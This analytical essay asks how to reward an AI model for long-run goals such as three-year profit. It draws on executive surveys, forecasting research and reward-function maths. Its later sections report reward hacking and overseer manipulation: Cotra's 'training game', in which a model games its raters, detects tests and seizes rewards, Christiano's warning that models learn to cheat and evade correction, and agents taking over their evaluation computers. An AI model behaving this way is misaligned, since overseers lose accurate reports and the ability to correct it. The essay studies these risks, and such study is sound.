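Managers of public companies already pursue a long-run objective while being judged on short-run measurements. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed financial executives at 401 firms. When asked what they might do if the firm was about to miss its quarterly earnings target, 79.9% agreed that they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55.3% agreed that they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. The survey also found that 78% would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother.

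One question isolates the effect of the earnings target. The firm has a 12% cost of capital and, near the end of the quarter, finds a project that returns 16% with no extra risk but would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share. The executives gave an average probability of 80% that their firm would take the project if it lowered earnings from $2.00 to $1.90, and 59% if it lowered them from $1.90 to $1.80. The project is equally good in both cases, but in the second it makes the firm miss the target.

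These executives presumably knew that the project was worth taking. Many felt they were choosing the lesser evil, because investors punish a missed target severely. Graham and colleagues accept that the executives may have made the best choice available under those conditions. This makes the survey more relevant to AI training, where the behaviour that earns the most reward may also sacrifice long-run value. An AI that understands a business well won't necessarily serve it better if it is rewarded for the quarterly figure.

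More accurate measurement wouldn't fix the problem either. Only 7.9% of the executives said they might change accounting assumptions to meet the target. One explained that auditors can question a firm's accounting but can't readily challenge real business decisions. If a firm cuts maintenance, its reported earnings are accurate, but the harm appears later. Similarly, a developer could prevent an AI from tampering with the revenue figures and still train it to harm the firm in the long run.

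The survey is limited because its questions were hypothetical and only 10.4% of the people approached replied. The answers also came soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when executives may have been more willing to admit to cutting spending than to adjusting the accounts. Graham and colleagues suspect that the real numbers are higher, because people are usually reluctant to admit to destroying value.

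### How Google measured a delayed effect

Showing more search adverts usually brings in more money at first, but people who see poor adverts learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Suppose a site shows 20% more adverts and the click rate eventually falls by 25%. Revenue first rises by 20% and then ends up 10% below where it started, since 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9. A two-week test might measure only the rise.

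The change in users' habits is hard to measure because it is small compared with the immediate effect of showing different adverts. To isolate it, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, showed one group of users changed adverts for around three months while another group saw the usual ones, then treated both groups identically. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked came from the habits they had formed. To follow the change as it happened, the researchers also showed the new adverts to a freshly chosen group each day and compared these newcomers with the people who had been seeing them for weeks.

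Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that ads blindness depended on the quality of the adverts people had already seen or clicked, including their relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google can measure these immediately, so Hohnhold and colleagues used them to build a model that could predict the long-term effect of a change without another three-month study. In 2011 Google changed its advert auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

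Early measurements can guide a firm towards a later outcome if the firm has first waited for some outcomes and learned which measurements predict them. This is slow even for Google. Each study gave the researchers a single data point, and they describe having "extremely small data at Google", which a complicated model could easily fit by chance. They were also predicting changes over months, in one well-understood part of the business. Their model worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the advert system, but they found changes to the page design much harder to predict. An AI in charge of a whole company could try many things the company had never tried, and past studies would give little idea of what its early numbers meant.

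## Rewarding a forecast of the outcome

An overseer can predict how an action will affect the long-run objective and base the reward on that prediction, rather than on sign-ups or sales. For example, a manager might read the model's plan, predict that it will add $2 million to profit over three years, and give it a score of 2 the same day. The developer then doesn't have to find a measurement that tracks profit, but depends on how well the manager predicts it.

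### The ideal reward

If the manager's forecasts were perfect, the reward would equal a quantity that researchers write as Q*(*s*, *a*). This is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts as well as possible from then on. The value function gives this total for a situation, while Q* gives it for each action available there. It satisfies

Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ max Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

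Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there, and γ is the discount factor. E means the average over everything that might happen.

Suppose a firm makes two decisions before its accounts close, and γ is 1. The first decision is whether to cut prices or redesign its product. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| First decision | Profit at once | Best profit from the second decision | Q* |
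|---|---|---|---|
| Cut prices | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Redesign the product | −4 | 10 | 6 |

A manager with perfect foresight gives the price cut a reward of 9 and the redesign a reward of 6. In myopic training, which reinforces each action only with its own immediate reward, the model learns to cut prices and then make the best second decision. The firm earns $9 million over the whole period, the most it can, even though training never passed credit back from later rewards.

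This works only if the training algorithm doesn't add the scores up. After a redesign, the best second decision scores 10, and after a price cut it scores 5. The redesign therefore totals 6 + 10 = 16 and the price cut 9 + 5 = 14, so a learner that maximises the sum would choose the redesign, leaving the firm $3 million worse off. The manager's first score already includes the later profit, so adding the second score counts that profit twice. Similarly, the agent that stayed on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge could collect the value of a promising position repeatedly.

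Q* also assumes that the agent will make the best later decisions, and a real model may not. A redesign that would make money under a brilliant product team may lose money under the model's management. The manager can instead predict what will happen given how the model actually behaves. Favouring the action with the best forecast still improves the policy, and in small problems, repeating this with new forecasts eventually leads to the optimal policy. But the manager has to revise the forecasts as the model changes.

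An overseer would find it hard to predict outcomes perfectly. A programmer can reward a Go program for winning without knowing which moves win games. But to reward each move by its Q*, the programmer would have to know how good every move was, and would need to play better than the program. An overseer can get help from other AIs, but a person or an AI still has to make the prediction.

### Approval and ordinary reward

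Any score for actions can be turned into an ordinary reward that makes the same actions optimal for a far-sighted learner. Let M(*s*, *a*) be the manager's approval of action *a* in situation *s*, whether or not the approval is wise. Define

R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = M(*s*, *a*) − γ max M(*s′*, *a′*)

and move the last term to the other side:

M(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ max M(*s′*, *a′*)

This has the same form as the equation for Q*, so M is the optimal Q-function for the reward R. A far-sighted learner trained on R therefore does best by always taking the action with the highest approval, just like a myopic learner trained on M.

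Adding up R over a series of actions shows why. As in potential-based shaping, most terms cancel, provided that γ is below 1 and the scores have a limit, or that nothing remains to score at the end. The total is

M(*s*₀, *a*₀) − γ[max M(*s*₁, *a′*) − M(*s*₁, *a*₁)] − γ²[max M(*s*₂, *a′*) − M(*s*₂, *a*₂)] − …

The learner gets the approval for its first action, then loses some reward each time it takes a later action that isn't the most approved one, so it can't gain by steering towards situations where the manager gives higher scores. In the firm, the converted reward is 9 − 5 = 4 for a price cut and 6 − 10 = −4 for a redesign. These are the firm's immediate profits, so the conversion has recovered the original reward.

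The equivalence means that the same actions are optimal under the manager's scores and under R, even if the scores are bad. If the manager approves of whichever plan has the smartest slides, that plan will be optimal under R too. R can also depend on the action itself, so it doesn't have to be a reward for some result in the world. The equivalence assumes that the model can't influence how the manager scores, and researchers disagree about how much myopic training helps when it can.

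It does show why a model trained myopically on accurate forecasts of three-year profit may still plan three years ahead. The reasoning that would help a far-sighted learner trained on the profit itself would also help this model. The model might get by with rules of thumb, or learn to predict the manager's opinion without thinking much about the firm. But when a decision is new and the manager judges it well, a model that can't predict its consequences will tend to choose worse.

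### Recursive forecasting

A developer has to train an AI to make these forecasts, and long-range forecasts take as long to check as long-range plans. *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal by Arun that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, describes a hypothetical model called Requiem. In August 2032, its forecasts for the next week or two are excellent, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best humans. Its forecast for the presidential election in November comes with polished, persuasive reasoning, but events soon contradict it, even on points that Requiem could normally have predicted.

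The developers rewarded Requiem soon after each answer, so they could check only the forecasts that came due within about a month. A reward model graded the rest on how good they looked. Requiem therefore learned to forecast the next month accurately but only to make its longer-range forecasts look good, although it could have made those accurate too.

Arun suggests replacing the three-month forecast with a chain of one-month forecasts:

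1. On 7 August, the developers ask the model what it will predict on 7 September about its October forecast of the election.
2. On 7 September, they ask what it will forecast on 7 October. They compare this answer with the August one and reward the August answer for being close.
3. On 7 October, they ask who will win, and use the answer to score September's.
4. On 7 November, they use the election result to score October's answer.

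Suppose the model puts a candidate's chances of winning at 60% in August, 65% in September and 40% in October, and the candidate loses. If the penalty for each forecast is the squared difference between it and the next one, with the October forecast compared to the outcome (0 for a loss), the penalties are 0.0025 for August, 0.0625 for September and 0.16 for October. The model never waits more than a month for a reward.

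The October model does best by giving its honest probability, because the election result will determine its score. The September model has to predict that probability. The October polls aren't available in September, but on average the October forecast should equal the September model's current best estimate. If the September model expected the October forecast to be too high, it would be expecting the October model to make a mistake that would lower its score. The same argument applies to the August model. Arun would explain this to the model, since the method relies on the model recognizing that accuracy is its best strategy.

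The proposal is for models that aim to get a high reward soon. If Requiem mainly aimed to please whoever was reading its answers, the chain wouldn't help.

### Temporal-difference learning

Recursive forecasting closely resembles temporal-difference (TD) learning, an established family of methods for estimating a value function. The basic update is

V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + α[*r* + γV(*s′*) − V(*s*)]

V(*s*) is the current estimate for situation *s*, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose a firm expects to make $10 million over the next three years. It makes $0.3 million in the first month and then expects $10.2 million from the rest. With γ = 1, the new total is $10.5 million, which is $0.5 million more than the original estimate. If α is 0.1, the update raises the estimate to $10.05 million. In the election example, *r* is zero because nothing before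 November counts as part of the result.

Arun points out that TD learning is mainly a way to make estimates more accurate, whereas recursive forecasting is meant to get a model to use an ability it already has. Recursive forecasting might therefore work before any training on the chain. This matters a great deal for slow outcomes, because TD learning can need many results. If a basic TD learner keeps a separate estimate for each month, the first three-year result corrects only the estimate for the last month. The next result helps correct the estimate for the month before, and so on. A developer who starts with a poor forecaster still has to wait for many results, or find them in old records.

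Errors can also build up along the chain. If the model doesn't know much about elections, this affects the forecast once, however many steps there are. But if a model forecasting profit sets every forecast $50,000 above what it expects its next one to be, the bias would add up over 36 monthly steps and make the first forecast $1.8 million too high. Arun calculates that this kind of bias grows in proportion to the length of the chain under squared-error scoring, and exponentially under logarithmic scoring, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Each step produces a visible error that training can correct, but how quickly this removes the bias depends on how strong the bias is.

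### When the method should work

Arun sets several conditions, and the profit example has trouble with most of them.

The final measurement has to be trustworthy. For a company, this means that the accounts after three years have to be honest. Without that measurement, the model could predict anything as long as its later predictions agreed. Arun worries that AIs could take control of the reward system before the outcome is measured. A forecaster that expected this would give the answers those AIs wanted. A less dramatic danger is that the measurement may not reflect the truth well. Suppose developers ask which method of finding hidden flaws in AIs will work best, and settle the question by trying the methods on models they have deliberately given flaws. The forecaster will then favour a method that does well on those models, even if it misses flaws that arise unintentionally.

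The forecast also shouldn't change the outcome much. In one of Arun's scenarios, several AI companies ask a shared forecaster whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. It predicts that most will speed up. Each company then decides that it can't risk falling behind, and speeds up. The forecast was right largely because the companies believed it. Arun expects the problem to get much harder if the AI acts in the world between forecasts, as an AI running a firm would.

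The model also has to believe that the developers will do what they say. If it thinks it is in a test and that nobody will score its August answer against September's, it may go back to writing whatever looks good. Arun thinks this could be a serious problem for developers who haven't built a record of keeping their word to AIs, though the method might work almost as well if the model expects them to follow through only some of the time.

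Finally, training a policy to maximise the forecast is too risky. Arun calls recursive forecasting "pretty fragile to optimization pressure", partly because a policy trained to improve any measurable long-term outcome may learn to tamper with the measurement. The forecaster might also learn to cooperate with its later copies to make rewards easier to get, though Arun isn't sure how serious this is.

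This last condition rules out the most obvious use of the method in training for profit, which is to have a recursive forecaster predict the firm's three-year profit and reward another model for raising the prediction. Tampering would also be a danger if the reward were based on the actual accounts after three years, since the model would have the same incentive to falsify them. But training on the forecast would also favour whatever the forecaster overrates, as with the surrogate index, and three years may pass before any accounts show the mistake. People could more safely use the forecaster to compare a few plans they had drawn up for other reasons.

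### Scoring forecasters against each other

Peer prediction is another way to score a forecast before the event. It compares a person's answer with other people's answers to the same question, instead of with that person's own later answer. Simply paying for agreement would encourage everyone to give the same answer to everything. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, used a method that guards against this. For each question, a forecaster's score is

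agreement with a peer on that question − agreement with the peer across two different questions

Each agreement counts as 1 if the two answers tend to occur together more often than by chance, and 0 otherwise. Two people who answer 90% to every question score zero, because their answers match just as well across different questions as on the same one.

Mandal and colleagues tested this on 891 online workers, who spent a week in October 2018 forecasting 18 events such as football results and the price of Bitcoin. One group was paid only for accuracy at the end, a second got daily payments based on peer prediction, a third got both kinds of payment, and a fourth was paid for accuracy but also heard each day how they ranked on the peer score. Daily payments made people update their forecasts more often but didn't make the forecasts better. The average final score in every group was between 0.717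 and 0.726, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the differences weren't significant. On easy questions, the daily payments lowered the accuracy of some combined forecasts.

The researchers expect the daily rankings to help more over longer periods, but a one-week experiment can't show this. Peer prediction would also be difficult to use on AI overseers, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and a score based on agreement could reward them for it.

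### How accurate forecasts are in 2026

AI forecasters have improved quickly. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares them with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that the best models were still 0.017 Brier points behind. The institute expected them to catch up around November 2026, but in July its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy.

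Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

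Other contests with fresh human forecasts are also close. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. Professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, but the cup covers only four months, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes. The ForecastBench questions resolved so far also lean towards the shortest horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

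Forecasts generally get worse as the event gets further away. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found this for both language models and prediction markets. Skill can partly make up for this. In a 2015 study that Hindustan Times describes, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

Researchers know much less about forecasts over many years. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that old forecasts of ten years or more were often too vague to score. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) could score forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes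 to borders. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

These results are encouraging for long-range forecasting, but Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that rarely change, such as national borders, to give the forecasters a fair chance. A company's profit can change much faster. The researchers also describe the samples as small and the forecasters as rushed.

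More capable models may even do worse on some long-range questions. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of possible values instead of the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They then calculated the correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy. A positive correlation means more capable models tended to forecast better.

| Data | Shortest horizon | Longest horizon |
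|---|---|---|
| Simulated strategy game | +0.67 | −0.42 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | +0.64 (2 weeks) | −0.41 (20 weeks) |

The problem appears when growth accelerates and may suddenly stop. More capable models raised their highest estimates to follow the growth, so they missed by more when it ended. In artificial data with steady growth and the same kind of crash, more capable models forecast better. They also did better in the strategy game when Merrill and colleagues asked only yes-or-no questions, as most forecasting benchmarks do. But scoring plans by future profit requires forecasting amounts, where an estimate ten times too high can do far more damage than in a yes-or-no question.

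The models saw most of these series as numbers without context, whereas an overseer would normally know what the figures meant. Naming the country and the start date fixed the problem for COVID-19 cases, and a description of the data helped with US house prices. But context made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could nearly always identify the crisis when asked. One model forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s noted that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but it still followed the trend and overshot by a factor of about seven million. An overseer could make a similar mistake with a start-up whose subscribers double every few months. If it expected the doubling to continue, it would give high scores to plans that spend heavily on growth.

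An overseer also has to forecast what will happen *if* the firm takes a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement, but thought AIs were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

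Even a correct conditional forecast can be a bad reward. Firms often cut prices because they are already losing customers, so low profits may follow price cuts even where the cuts help. A forecaster that has learned this pattern would correctly predict low profits after a price cut, but using that forecast as a reward would teach the model to avoid a useful action. The overseer has to predict the effect of the action itself. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what happens. They can't do the same with a real company, so a developer would have to hope that skill at predicting the effects of decisions carries over from the game.

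## When pursuing the long-run goal earns the most reward

An overseer who predicts three-year profit will sometimes be wrong, and a model can earn reward from those mistakes as well as from actions that raise profit. Carlsmith still thinks that working for the three-year profit might earn the most reward. He compares the situation to a performance review. An employee could spend part of the week studying the supervisor's tastes, but that would leave less time for the work the supervisor rewards. If the supervisor judges well and is hard to manipulate, a colleague who cares only about the profit would do as well or better in the review.

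The argument has four premises:

1. The overseer gives the highest reward to the action that is best for the long-run objective.
2. The model can't change this by deceiving or pressuring the overseer, or by tampering with the scores.
3. Thinking about the overseer costs the model something, such as time it could have spent on the task.
4. Training finds the policy that earns the most reward.

A goal-pursuer is a model that chooses actions for their effect on the long-run objective, and a reward-seeker is one that chooses them for the reward it expects. If the first two premises hold, no model can earn more reward than a capable goal-pursuer. The third premise implies that the goal-pursuer earns more than the reward-seeker, and the fourth implies that this difference affects what training produces. No real overseer is always right, so a developer needs to know how much overseer error would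 make the argument fail.

### Three plans for a firm

Let V(*a*) be the true worth of action *a* for the long-run objective, and E(*a*) the overseer's error. The reward is

R(*a*) = V(*a*) + E(*a*)

V is an average over all possible outcomes, given what the model could know when it acted, so bad luck doesn't count as an oversight error. Suppose a model can take one of three actions for a firm this month. Amounts are in millions of dollars of three-year profit.

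| Action | True worth, V | Error, E | Reward, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a durable product | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Cut prices | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Write a persuasive report | 2 | 9 | 11 |

The manager judges the product correctly, slightly overrates the price cut, and greatly overrates the report. A goal-pursuer develops the product and earns a reward of 10, while a reward-seeker writes the report and earns 11, and the firm makes $8 million less than it could have.

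Now suppose the reward-seeker has to study the manager to learn what kind of report they like, and the time this takes lowers its score by 1.5. It ends up with 9.5, so the goal-pursuer scores higher.

The developer could also improve the manager's judgement. If the manager overrates the report by 5 instead of 9, the report scores 7 and both models develop the product. Any error below 8 would also lead them to develop it. Correcting the manager's view of price cuts would not change either model's choice, because the price cut would not score highest either way.

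### How much a reward-seeker can gain

Let *g* be the action with the highest true worth, which the goal-pursuer chooses, and *r* the action with the highest reward, which the reward-seeker chooses. Assume that both models know V and R for every available action, that they carry out their choices equally well, and that thinking is free. Then

R(*r*) ≥ R(*g*)

because *r* has the highest reward of all the available actions, and *g* is one of them. A costless reward-seeker therefore never earns less than an equally able goal-pursuer. They tie when *g* also has the highest reward, which means that the errors haven't changed the top choice. If studying the overseer costs *c*, the reward-seeker is left with R(*r*) − *c*, so the goal-pursuer earns more only if *c* is greater than R(*r*) − R(*g*).

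Even a reward-seeker can't do much harm if all the errors are small. Suppose every error lies between −ε and +ε. Then

V(*r*) = R(*r*) − E(*r*)
≥ R(*r*) − ε
≥ R(*g*) − ε
= V(*g*) + E(*g*) − ε
≥ V(*g*) − 2ε

so choosing by reward loses at most 2ε of long-run worth. The loss can come close to this limit. If errors can be as large as $1 million, a manager might score a $10 million plan at 9 and an $8.1 million plan at 9.1, and the reward-seeker's choice would lose the firm $1.9 million.

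The definition of R also gives an exact relation between the reward gained and the worth lost:

[R(*r*) − R(*g*)] + [V(*g*) − V(*r*)] = E(*r*) − E(*g*)

The left side adds the reward-seeker's extra reward to the long-run worth it gives up. Neither amount can be negative, and their sum equals the difference between the two errors. For the persuasive report, the sum is 1 + 8 = 9. A manager who overrates every plan by $50 million does no harm, because the differences between plans stay the same. But a very small gain in reward can come with a very large loss for the firm, as with the persuasive report, and training responds only to the reward.

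This also means the extra reward can't exceed 2ε. If studying the overseer always reduces reward by more than that, the goal-pursuer earns more reward whatever the errors are.

The second premise is needed because the bound is only useful if ε covers everything the model can do. A model that can threaten the manager or edit the stored scores has an action whose error is as large as the scoring system allows. This is a practical worry, since Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers that ran their evaluation.

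### What it costs to think about the overseer

Carlsmith's employee saves time by ignoring the supervisor, but an AI may save much less. If the same kind of report impresses the manager every time, training can make writing such reports a habit, so the model no longer has to work out what the manager will like. Training also doesn't penalize extra thinking unless it lowers the score, for instance by using up a time limit. And a clever reward-seeker wouldn't study the manager when doing so would lower its total reward. In the example where studying the manager reduces the reward by 1.5, it could develop the product instead and tie with the goal-pursuer, provided it could tell with little effort that this was the better choice.

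The goal-pursuer also has to think, and its task may be harder than the reward-seeker's. Estimating three-year profit takes a good understanding of the firm and its customers. The reward-seeker only has to predict the manager's judgment, which is easy if the manager relies on a few rules of thumb. This advantage shrinks as the manager gets better at forecasting profit, because predicting an accurate forecast is about as hard as predicting the profit itself.

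So the third premise can break a tie or make up for a small gap in reward, but it is too weak to compensate for an overseer's large mistakes when a model can predict them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the quality of the oversight.

### Why average accuracy isn't enough

Suppose every plan is worth between zero and $10 million, and a manager judges 9,999 of every 10,000 plans perfectly but overrates the other one by $20 million. The manager's average error is only $2,000. A reward-seeker that considers 100 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one that the manager overrates. With the same manager, a reward-seeker that considers a million plans will find about a hundred, and it will choose one of them because the manager values each at $20 million or more and every other plan at $10 million or less.

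More ordinary errors also get larger at the extremes. Suppose the errors on *n* plans are independent and follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If M is the largest of them, then

mean(M) ≤ σ√(2 ln *n*)

To prove this, take any positive number *t*. Then

exp(*t* · mean(M)) ≤ mean(exp(*t*M)) ≤ *n* · exp(*t*²σ²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. For the second step, exp(*t*M) is no larger than the sum of the exponentials for all *n* errors, and each of those has an average of exp(*t*²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives

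mean(M) ≤ (ln *n*)/*t* + *t*σ²/2

The right side is smallest when *t* = √(2 ln *n*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln *n*). The table compares this limit with the approximate true averages.

| Plans considered | Limit | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1σ | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 3.0σ | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 4.3σ | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3σ | 4.9σ |

If a manager's errors have a standard deviation of $1 million, the largest overestimate among a million plans will be almost $5 million on average. To keep the limit where it was for 100 plans, the standard deviation would have to fall to about $0.58 million, a modest reduction for a search ten thousand times as wide. Similar plans are likely to have similar errors, so the largest overestimate among a million variations on one plan would usually be smaller than among a million unrelated plans. The limit still applies to those variations, because the proof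 doesn't require the errors to be independent.

A reward-seeker picks the plan with the highest sum of true worth and error, which may not be the plan with the largest error. Suppose the true worth of the plans is also normally distributed, with the same spread as the errors and independent of them. On average, the plan with the highest reward then beats the average plan by 71% as much as the best plan does. Among 100 plans, it is worth about 1.8σ more than average, compared with 2.5σ for the best plan. Among a million, it is worth about 3.4σ more, compared with 4.9σ. Searching a million plans instead of 100 roughly doubles the loss relative to the best plan, but still leaves the firm better off.

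A wider search can leave the firm worse off if the plans that the manager badly overrates are bad. Suppose that in the example with the rare $20 million mistakes, all the overrated plans are worthless. A model that considers 100 plans will usually choose the best of them, while a model that considers a million will almost certainly choose a worthless one. So the manager's typical error matters less to a developer than whether the worst errors are large enough to lift a bad plan above the best good one. A test on randomly chosen plans would probably miss those errors.

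Even if a model never thinks about the manager, it will try different things on different attempts. Training then reinforces whichever attempts score highest, including those the manager overrates.

### The training game

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) made an influential case that human overseers will make errors that a model can exploit. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance. By the end, Alex can do scientific research, and it understands both its own training and the psychology of the people who score it. Cotra argues that such a model would learn to "play the training game", meaning it would make its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma's researchers and knowingly disregard what they wanted whenever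 that earned more reward.

The argument depends on the errors being systematic. If a manager's scores vary with their mood, the model can't plan around this, and over many attempts the effect averages out. But Cotra points out that people are wrong in predictable ways. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding any evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun. People also undervalue protection against rare disasters. In the example closest to the profit case, Alex could make a company's supply chain more efficient day to day while leaving it more exposed to rare but very costly shortages.

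To illustrate the formula, suppose that cutting a firm's spare stock saves $1 million a year but adds a 5% chance each year of a $40 million shortage. The expected cost of shortages rises by $2 million a year, so the change loses the firm $1 million a year on average. A manager who overlooks the shortages will score the change at +1 instead of −1. In most years no shortage will occur, so the accounts will seem to confirm the manager's score.

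Cotra considers the obvious remedies and thinks they would mostly change how the model plays the training game. If Magma hires more thoughtful people to give feedback, the model has an incentive to manipulate them. If Magma tests the model in situations where it might misbehave, the model has an incentive to work out how likely it is to be in a test. Honesty can at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if training contains no situation in which the model could see that dishonesty would earn more. If there are even a few such situations, the best strategy is to play the training game and watch for them. If the two strategies did earn equal reward, Cotra thinks it isn't clear which one training would produce, though she suspects the training game.

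This agrees with the inequality when a reward-seeker loses no reward by looking for opportunities to exploit the overseer, but Cotra's condition is too strict when looking lowers its reward. Suppose one task in 100 offers such an opportunity, and exploiting it gains 1 point, as it did with the persuasive report. The average gain is 0.01 points a task. If looking lowers the reward by more than that on every task, honest work earns more, even though the oversight isn't perfect. A developer can therefore gain something by making exploitable mistakes rare as well as small. But the benefit may be slight, because a capable model might notice most opportunities while doing the task.

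Cotra doesn't think this kind of manipulation would be catastrophic in itself, since employees and advertisers do similar things all the time. The danger in her story comes after the company has released many copies of Alex to do research. The copies change the world so quickly that people can no longer judge individual decisions and rely on crude measures, such as whether profits are rising. By then, the copies may be able to take control of the rewards, and a model that seeks reward would earn the most by doing so. In the essay's *Appendices* on the Cold Takes blog, Cotra expects this to happen eventually unless developers change strategy, even if they test for unintended behaviour and adjust the training to remove it.

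The essay's overall conclusion, that a takeover is more likely than not, rests on three assumptions: that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this way of training is enough to get there, and that they take only basic precautions. Cotra made the last assumption to see what would follow, and doesn't claim that companies will behave this way. The argument about incentives depends only on an overseer having predictable blind spots and a model knowing about them.

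### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano gave a more urgent version of the case in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He warned of a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military.

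According to the summary in Christiano and Wiblin, his reason is that current training produces models that pursue high scores, increasingly by cheating, lying and manipulating people. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Fakti's *Paul Christiano*, a news report on the lecture, says he thinks this could escalate until a model treats both the restrictions and the people who impose them as obstacles to its task. In terms of the four premises, the overseer makes mistakes, the model learns to exploit them, and a sufficiently capable model then stops the overseer from correcting them.

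Christiano also doubts that the human judgement he helped bring into training can keep up. In October he told reporters that training on human judgement is very hard to scale and will probably break down at some point (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*). He expects people to find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow, and so to have to rely on AIs to check other AIs.

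He stresses that he has no model for calculating the risk and that any figure is a personal judgement. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) gives his September estimates of a catastrophic loss of control as 4% within one year and 15% within three. In a podcast interview after the lectures, he said that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. If developers went as fast as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%.

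Those estimates depend on many things besides oversight, including how soon AI speeds up AI research and how governments respond. Someone could accept everything Christiano believes about training and still expect developers to stop a misbehaving model in time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, largely shares his alarm but suspects many people won't believe that a model taking over its own evaluation could lead to something humanity can't recover from. The model might get its reward and then not try to control anything else, or people might notice before the damage was irreversible.

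The warning matters for the profit example because penalties can teach concealment. A manager who discovers and punishes a misleading report reduces the error on that report, but the next misleading report may be one the manager can't recognise.

### Correcting the errors

A developer can discourage misleading reports without catching all of them. Suppose an auditor catches a fraction *q* of the persuasive reports and scores them zero. The expected reward for writing one is then 11(1 − *q*). Developing the product earns 10, so it becomes the better choice once the auditor catches just over 9% of the reports.

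The figure is so low because the model can also earn a good reward honestly. If the best honest plan were worth only 2, the auditor would have to catch about 82% of the misleading reports. Correction should therefore work best on tasks that the model can do well, where honest work earns a high reward. A harsher penalty would lower both figures, but it would also punish honest work that the auditor misjudged, which might teach the model to avoid anything unusual.

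Developers seem to have made some progress. The security company Gray Swan tested how often models cheat in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and above 10% for models from several other developers. But a test like this can count only the cheating it detects, and Christiano is concerned about cheating that becomes harder to detect.

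### Improving the overseer along with the model

If a stronger model can search more plans, it can also help people check more of them. The manager could ask a copy of the model to look for flaws in each proposal, or to explain what the manager would object to if they understood the proposal. If errors are normally distributed, the overseer needs to improve only slowly as the search widens. Carlsmith's supervisor only needs to be good enough that gaming the review isn't worth it.

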